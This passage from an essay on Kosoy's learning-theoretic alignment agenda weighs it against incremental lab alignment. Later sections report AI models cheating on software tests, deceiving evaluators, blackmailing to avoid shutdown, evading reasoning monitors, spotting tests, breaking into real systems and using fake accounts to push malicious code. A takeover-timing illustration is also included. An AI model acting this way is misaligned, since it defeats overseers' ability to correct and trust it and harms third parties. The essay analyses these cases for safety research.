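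The theory also covers worlds that contain a predictor of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box or take both it and a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the second box. Kosoy told Petillo that she had shown infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in problems like this, even though they cannot simulate the predictor.

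Infra-Bayesianism relaxes the requirement for a true hypothesis without removing it. The agent no longer has to describe the world completely, but at least one of its partial descriptions still has to be true and detailed enough to act on. A description such as "anything may happen" is true but too vague to guide action. Whether an agent of realistic size can hold partial descriptions that are both true and useful is an open question. A regret bound doesn't answer it, because the existence of such a description is one of the bound's assumptions.

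### Physicalist Superimitation

Kosoy's proposal for an aligned AI, Physicalist Superimitation, uses these ideas to let an AI find its user, work out what that person values and pursue it more effectively than the person could. She has since renamed it "computational superimitation", so the COSI that Wyeth discussed is the same proposal under a newer name. In outline, the AI does the following for each hypothesis it holds about the universe:

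1. It works out which computations the universe is running, and which of those are agents. A human mind counts as a computation here, so the evidence includes thoughts as well as visible behaviour.
2. It picks out the user by cause and effect. If the AI starts up in a room with one person who reads all its output while it watches through a camera, the two influence each other more quickly and directly than the AI and anyone else do.
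3. It discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one.
4. It infers the user's goals from the user as they were before the AI began to affect them. The AI then gains nothing by changing the person into someone easier to please.

The AI then chooses the action that best serves the user's goals, averaged over the remaining hypotheses. In a later refinement, the possible users bargain with each other instead. This describes what the AI should aim at but doesn't include an algorithm for it. Kosoy expects the algorithm to come much later.

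The second step responds to the kind of problem Wyeth raised, in which an AI becomes its own user by seizing a terminal. Here the terminal is only a clue to who the user is. Kosoy notes that for this clue to work, the room must contain no other agents, and designers must correctly set the threshold for what counts as an agent.

She also proposes a criterion for success, under which an AI is aligned if it maximizes the user's expected satisfaction as judged by the user's own beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, because it can start from the same beliefs and collect more evidence. The criterion is meant to exclude an AI that adopts a hypothesis its user would have rejected, such as the hypothesis that it lives in a simulation run by somebody with other aims. Kosoy's argument that the AI would meet the criterion relies on a conjecture that two agents of the right type, with similar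 starting beliefs and mostly shared evidence, will come to agree. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and she is unsure whether humans are agents of the right type.

The underlying framework also did not let an agent place negative value on a computation. Kosoy later called this by far the framework's biggest problem. If a user cared very much that nobody runs a simulation of a person in agony, the AI would have ignored this. Kosoy reports that she now has a seemingly satisfactory solution.

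### Results so far

Most of the published theorems concern learning under partial descriptions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that makes repeated decisions when each hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions. It defines a measure of how much reward the agent may lose while its choices fail to reveal which hypothesis is true, and uses it to characterize when good regret bounds are possible. For one kind of reinforcement learning, the paper reduces the growth of regret over T episodes from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2). Ignoring factors for the size of the problem, this lowers regret over a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, though.

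In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considered a learner that may give several answers at once. For example, after "2=" in a Python file, the only legal next character is another "=", but many characters are legal after "2==". A prediction is correct if it includes the character that comes next and none that the true rule forbids. Kosoy proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable number of mistakes in N predictions stays constant, grows like the square root of N, or grows in proportion to N. The proof assumes that the true rule is among the learner's hypotheses.

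*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learner for a special case of the infra-Bayesian problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks an option and simple linear equations constrain the average outcome. It also shows that several small generalizations are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve them unless P equals NP. Kosoy and Pathak call the work "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment may require.

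A separate series of papers is aimed at finding a practical substitute for AIXI's method of prediction. Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for sequences that a short list of rules can build by joining smaller pieces into larger ones. The number of mistakes is at most proportional to the size of the list times the logarithm of the sequence's length. For a million symbols and a list of size 50, that is about 1,000 mistakes, up to a constant factor. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) gives an especially fast algorithm that needs very little memory on highly structured sequences, but it covers a narrower class of patterns than the second paper in the series. It is not known whether this trade-off is avoidable. All of these sequences are deterministic, and the predictor takes no actions.

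These theorems are real progress on the first two gaps but a long way from an alignment guarantee. None of them is about an AI that finds its user and learns what that person values. Kosoy plans to solve the foundational problems first, then turn Physicalist Superimitation, now an informal proposal, into a rigorous toy model, and then gradually make the model's assumptions more realistic. Even at the "semi-realistic" stage, the model would describe an AI that people could perhaps build if all capability research stopped and they had a century to do it.

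### AI that proves theorems

In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that the bottleneck was competent researchers, because the agenda still had more problems ready to work on than people to work on them. She had also argued that many of the problems can be tackled in parallel. That makes the agenda unusually well suited to help from AI, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 suggests that this help could be substantial. A handful of human researchers may soon be able to try hundreds of conjectures at once.

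Another reviewer of the article wrote that people like to talk about automating alignment research, but few think hard about what "those armies of researchers" should do. The reviewer offered Kosoy's problems as one possible answer. A commenter disagreed, calling safety work based on AIXI overrated compared with agendas that rely on automated research. These views conflict less than they seem to, since automated researchers also need problems to work on.

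The Riemann hypothesis, however, has had a precise statement since 1859. In LTA, much of the work is finding the right statement, and a wrong one can look reasonable. The bound that fails in the password game is one example. Another is the usual standard in adversarial reinforcement learning, which compares the agent with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy point out that under this standard, regret in some infra-Bayesian problems grows exponentially with episode length, and they use the best worst case instead.

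A definition can also be too easy to satisfy. One example requires a learner to run in polynomial time and have regret that grows more slowly than T. Kosoy and Pathak explain that a hopelessly slow learner can meet this definition by postponing its calculations until it has so much data that they count as fast relative to its size. Such a learner is useless in practice, so an AI given this definition could return a correct proof of something nobody wanted. Kosoy and Pathak therefore require total regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1, apart from a factor for the size of the problem.

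AI can also help by quickly finding counterexamples, which are often the best evidence that a definition is wrong. Kosoy had conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour nearly determines its goals, but this is false, because changing how much the agent values outcomes it never brings about need not change what it does. An AI might have found that in minutes. Testing whether a definition of a person's values captures what the person cares about is much harder, since that is a claim about people as well as mathematics. Even after a computer confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, somebody still has to judge whether the "user" in the theorem corresponds to the real person.

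## The incrementalist metastrategy and Kosoy's three objections

Leading AI companies are not waiting for a theory of this kind. Kosoy writes a careful version of their approach as a loop of six steps:

1. Developers find an advance in AI capability by any means, including trial and error.
2. They look for a way to align the new design, preferring methods that they expect to work on later designs too.
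3. They check the result with experiments and interpretability tools.
4. If the check fails, they return to step 2.
5. If AI at this level is capable enough, they deploy an AI defense system.
6. They return to step 1.

Most of the safety comes from step 4, which stops developers from adding capability to a system they haven't aligned. Kosoy judges both the loop's "design", meaning the best version anyone could carry out, and its "implementation", meaning what labs actually do when they claim to follow it. Better management or regulation could fix a flaw in the implementation but not one in the design.

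### The case for going step by step

In his 2022 article, Christiano defends experiment by separating two claims that he thinks Yudkowsky conflates. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, because they may not survive a failure. But he denies that they can learn nothing from earlier failures, and expects a lot of feedback from weaker systems. He also expects each advance to add only a little capability. If so, step 2 usually means a small repair to a method that already works.

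Jan Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, adds evidence from a lab in *Alignment is not solved*. He became nervous in early 2025, when developers greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and most such models would blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. By the end of the year he thought the problem was manageable.

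Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. One AI receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can avoid only by harming people, and tries to make the target misbehave. Another AI judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. By this measure, Claude models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. The remedies were simple, mostly extra training data and prompts aimed at the bad behaviour. The measured rate at which models acting on their own harmed people to reach a goal fell to essentially zero.

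Leike thinks no one knows how to align superintelligence. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. His plan is to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and can be trusted to do it, then leave the problem of aligning superintelligence to that AI. He thinks a series of small improvements to existing models will be enough to get there, so safeguards can improve along with the models. Kosoy's loop ends with a defense system, but in Leike's version people can hand over the work earlier, to a much weaker AI.

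Research is difficult to automate because it takes judgement. Leike reports that his colleagues spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. One reader objected that automated researchers built from the same model would share blind spots, with no independent group to catch their errors. Leike shared this worry but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. Relying on human evaluation is reasonable while people can follow the research, but Leike also thinks that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could make this period short.

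A lab's plan can be quite specific. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company set a goal for testing the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. By January 2027, it would have an internal method for finding ways past the filters that was at least as good as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It met the goal in October. Outsiders can hold a company to a promise like this, but it concerns misuse by people, and they can learn little from it about what the AI itself would do.

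Some researchers who think alignment is solvable say that solving it depends on political support. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, given significant investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. Incrementalism therefore has the same political problem as the conservative metastrategy.

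### Information security

While a careful lab works through steps 2 to 4, a careless one can take the new capability and build further advances on it. Even the best version of the loop therefore needs secrecy until the new system is aligned, a government that stops others from racing ahead, or enough of both. Kosoy thinks this makes the whole approach less feasible.

She also thought that labs in 2023 fell far short of it. They shared many technical details and did not select employees for exceptional trustworthiness. Staff could carry knowledge to their next employer, and a company could rarely prove that they had broken a confidentiality agreement. She doubted that the labs' cybersecurity was much better.

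The time before others catch up is now fairly easy to estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No open model had beaten that score by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would give them more time than the public dates show.

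Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public scores may overstate how well open models perform. The gap between the largest companies is much smaller. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, and both models came out in November.

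These lags don't prove that secrets leaked, since rivals also make their own discoveries, but either way they limit the time for steps 2 to 4. Alignment work on the original model also doesn't protect anyone from the copy. Leike points out that simple training changes behaviour so effectively that it would be easy to make a malicious Claude that was just as capable. Anyone with the right skills could do the same to a model they had downloaded.

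Kosoy recognizes that theoretical work can also advance AI capabilities, but she gives two reasons to worry about it less. Only some theoretical results help people build stronger AI, and those usually need further work before anyone can use them. Also, if dangerous advances come only from solid theory, people have a better chance of foreseeing the risks. Failing to halt AI development would then do less damage to the conservative metastrategy. Incrementalists, by contrast, work directly on opaque systems that developers find by trial and error and select for capability. Kosoy compares their rationale to the one for gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it.

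The first reason holds for most of her own agenda. But she wants researchers to leave some theorems until last, such as one that greatly reduced the data a learner needs. Leaking a theorem like that could be worse than leaking a model, because it fits in a short paper and applies to every later system. The further work of turning a published theorem into a working program is also a weaker barrier than it was in 2023. Leike reports that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code by the start of 2026.

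The second reason holds only if other developers also wait for theory, and without a halt they won't. Theory would still help careless developers less on average, because most of it gives them nothing, while every successful pass through step 1 produces something they would want. An incrementalist can reply that a rival would have found the same advance a few months later, so the harm is only a few months' acceleration. The strength of this reply depends on how much rivals learn from the leader, which can't be determined from the lags.

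### Measuring alignment

Step 3 requires developers to know whether a system is aligned. Under the easiest test, which Kosoy calls the economic criterion, an AI is aligned if it follows its designers' intentions closely enough to sell. She believed that labs in 2023 relied almost entirely on this test.

An AI can behave well for years and then suddenly revolt, even if its abilities grow smoothly. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with goals of its own values its present position at 40, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It will cooperate as long as it thinks a takeover has less than a 40% chance of success. If its estimate rises by one percentage point a month, people will see perfect behaviour at 39% and a revolt two months later. In Kosoy's scenario, they have by then gradually handed the economy over to AIs. Even if they notice problems earlier, the money at stake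 makes it hard to slow down.

Tests before release don't remove this danger, because an AI that recognizes a test can behave well until it is over. Leike has some evidence that this effect was small in 2025. His colleagues found that one training dataset was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. When they removed the dataset, the model became less aware and its measured misalignment fell. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, measured misalignment should have risen.

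Evidence from later models is less reassuring. OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz quoted it in November 2026, says the model showed more signs of detecting when it was under evaluation. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the text can therefore check less of such a model's reasoning.

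Kosoy concludes that before developers can complete the loop even once, they need interpretability tools that can detect any unintended motivation. They also need to know that the tools work. She saw neither a theory nor another reliable measurement to check these tools against, whereas a thermometer can be checked against another thermometer or a theory of heat.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that offers a partial answer. The method trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description alone. A good reconstruction means that the description carries information about the state, though the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases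 in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. In a separate experiment, AI investigators examining a model deliberately made misaligned did better with the tool than without it.

Researchers can plant a fault to get a known answer without any general theory, so there is some hope of meeting Kosoy's demand for validation. But a fault that arises by accident may look quite different from one that people know how to plant. The tools are also still far from detecting *any* unintended motivation. Lindsey says that Anthropic's production monitors, which build on tools of this kind, are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. His team has largely moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can produce benefits within about 18 months.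 Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

The security incidents of 2026 show how much the checks failed to catch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

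One of the four cases dates from January 2026, the month of Leike's essay, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This second search found all four cases again and no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that such break-ins are rare, though it relies on one Claude model to recognize another's misconduct.

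The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a separate incident in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In one, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. This is the difficulty Kosoy described, since two expert organizations could not agree on whether the models had really improved.

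Her account of what labs do is nonetheless out of date, because Anthropic now takes steps that an economic criterion alone would not require. It examines models' internal states before release, monitors them afterwards and publishes investigations of their misconduct. Its *Alignment* page lists another such report, from October 2026, on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Leike also describes a case in which the loop worked as intended. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and the company trained most of it away before release.

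Her other complaint about implementation has held up better. She argued that labs don't really follow the loop, because they keep adding capability while their products are visibly misaligned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards. Under a strict reading of step 4, it should have solved them before moving on to a stronger model, but it released the stronger model and kept working on them.

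### Unpredictable progress

Kosoy expected progress in AI to be uneven, and saw two dangers in that. An innovation might change the design of AI so much that the old alignment methods no longer worked, leaving researchers stuck in steps 2 and 3 for a long time while the innovation leaked. Or an innovation might make the strongest AI much stronger than the strongest aligned AI. If that gap were large enough, whoever or whatever controlled the stronger system could overpower everyone else. Even a smaller gap could leave responsible developers trying to catch up with irresponsible ones who would otherwise have been too weak to compete.

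The expansion of reinforcement learning is a fair test of the first danger, because it changed how developers made models and brought new kinds of misbehaviour. According to Leike, researchers got these under control in months with simple methods. But the change was moderate, since the systems were still language models whose work people could read. Losing readable reasoning would be a bigger change, because monitors and human reviewers both depend on it.

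The second danger is greatest if AI becomes good at improving AI. Christiano thinks this would speed progress up only gradually, since AI would begin by contributing about as much as human researchers already do. He has modelled the process with the equation

dx/dt = x²,

where x is the level of capability. Doubling x also doubles the percentage rate at which it grows. The solution is a hyperbola, x = 1/(T − t), which rises smoothly but goes to infinity at time T. No real quantity does that, so T is better read as the time when progress becomes too fast for the model to describe.

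Kosoy suggested that there might be two such curves. One describes AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways, for example by writing their tools. The other describes AI designed specifically for improving itself, which starts out worse but grows faster. Actual capability is whichever is higher. As an illustration, let the first curve be 1/(10 − t) and the second 1/(4(5 − t)), with t in years:

| Year | Ordinary help | Designed for self-improvement |
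|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 3.33 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 4.5 | 0.182 | 0.500 |
| 4.9 | 0.196 | 2.500 |

The curves meet when 10 − t = 4(5 − t), which gives t = 10/3, or about 3.3 years. Both curves are at 0.15 there, so capability doesn't jump, but its growth rate quadruples from 0.0225 to 0.09 per year, and the explosion moves from year 10 to year 5. People who thought they had 6.7 years left now have 1.7. Anyone who had measured only the best available AI would have had no warning, because the second curve was below the first until then.

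This shows that a sudden acceleration is compatible with smooth curves, but it gives no reason to think the second curve exists. Kosoy says she has theoretical models in which powerful self-improvement comes early, but she does not set them out in the review.

METR's report of November 2026 is the best evidence on the actual pace. It measures the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase per year.

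A trend this regular counts against Kosoy's expectation of erratic progress. She had argued that AI lacked several important properties of human thought, and that each would probably bring a spurt of progress when it arrived. Either the tasks METR uses did not require these properties, or developers found them without causing a visible jump. The lead a company gets from being first also looks modest, and is unlikely to let it overpower everyone else. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which means the best closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long.

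The trend does not rule out her two curves, because the record before they cross would look the same with or without the second one. One commenter on her review expected both patterns, with gradual progress until AI can do research on its own and then a jump to superintelligence within months. The doubling time may also not be constant. Mozilla, using METR's data, estimated 5.5 months for closed models. METR's figure is lower, which could be due to a different choice of models and tasks or to acceleration. In Christiano's equation, progress accelerates so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

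Progress that is smooth on average can also include surprises in particular fields. In December 2026, after advances in cryptography, eight large technology companies and the US government urged a rapid move to new encryption methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that AI will keep gaining abilities people had not considered in advance. Developers can't easily prepare checks for abilities they don't expect.

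Even a predictable pace may be too fast to manage. If the trend continues and a lab needs six months to align and check a new system, the best systems elsewhere will be handling tasks about three times as long by the time the lab finishes.
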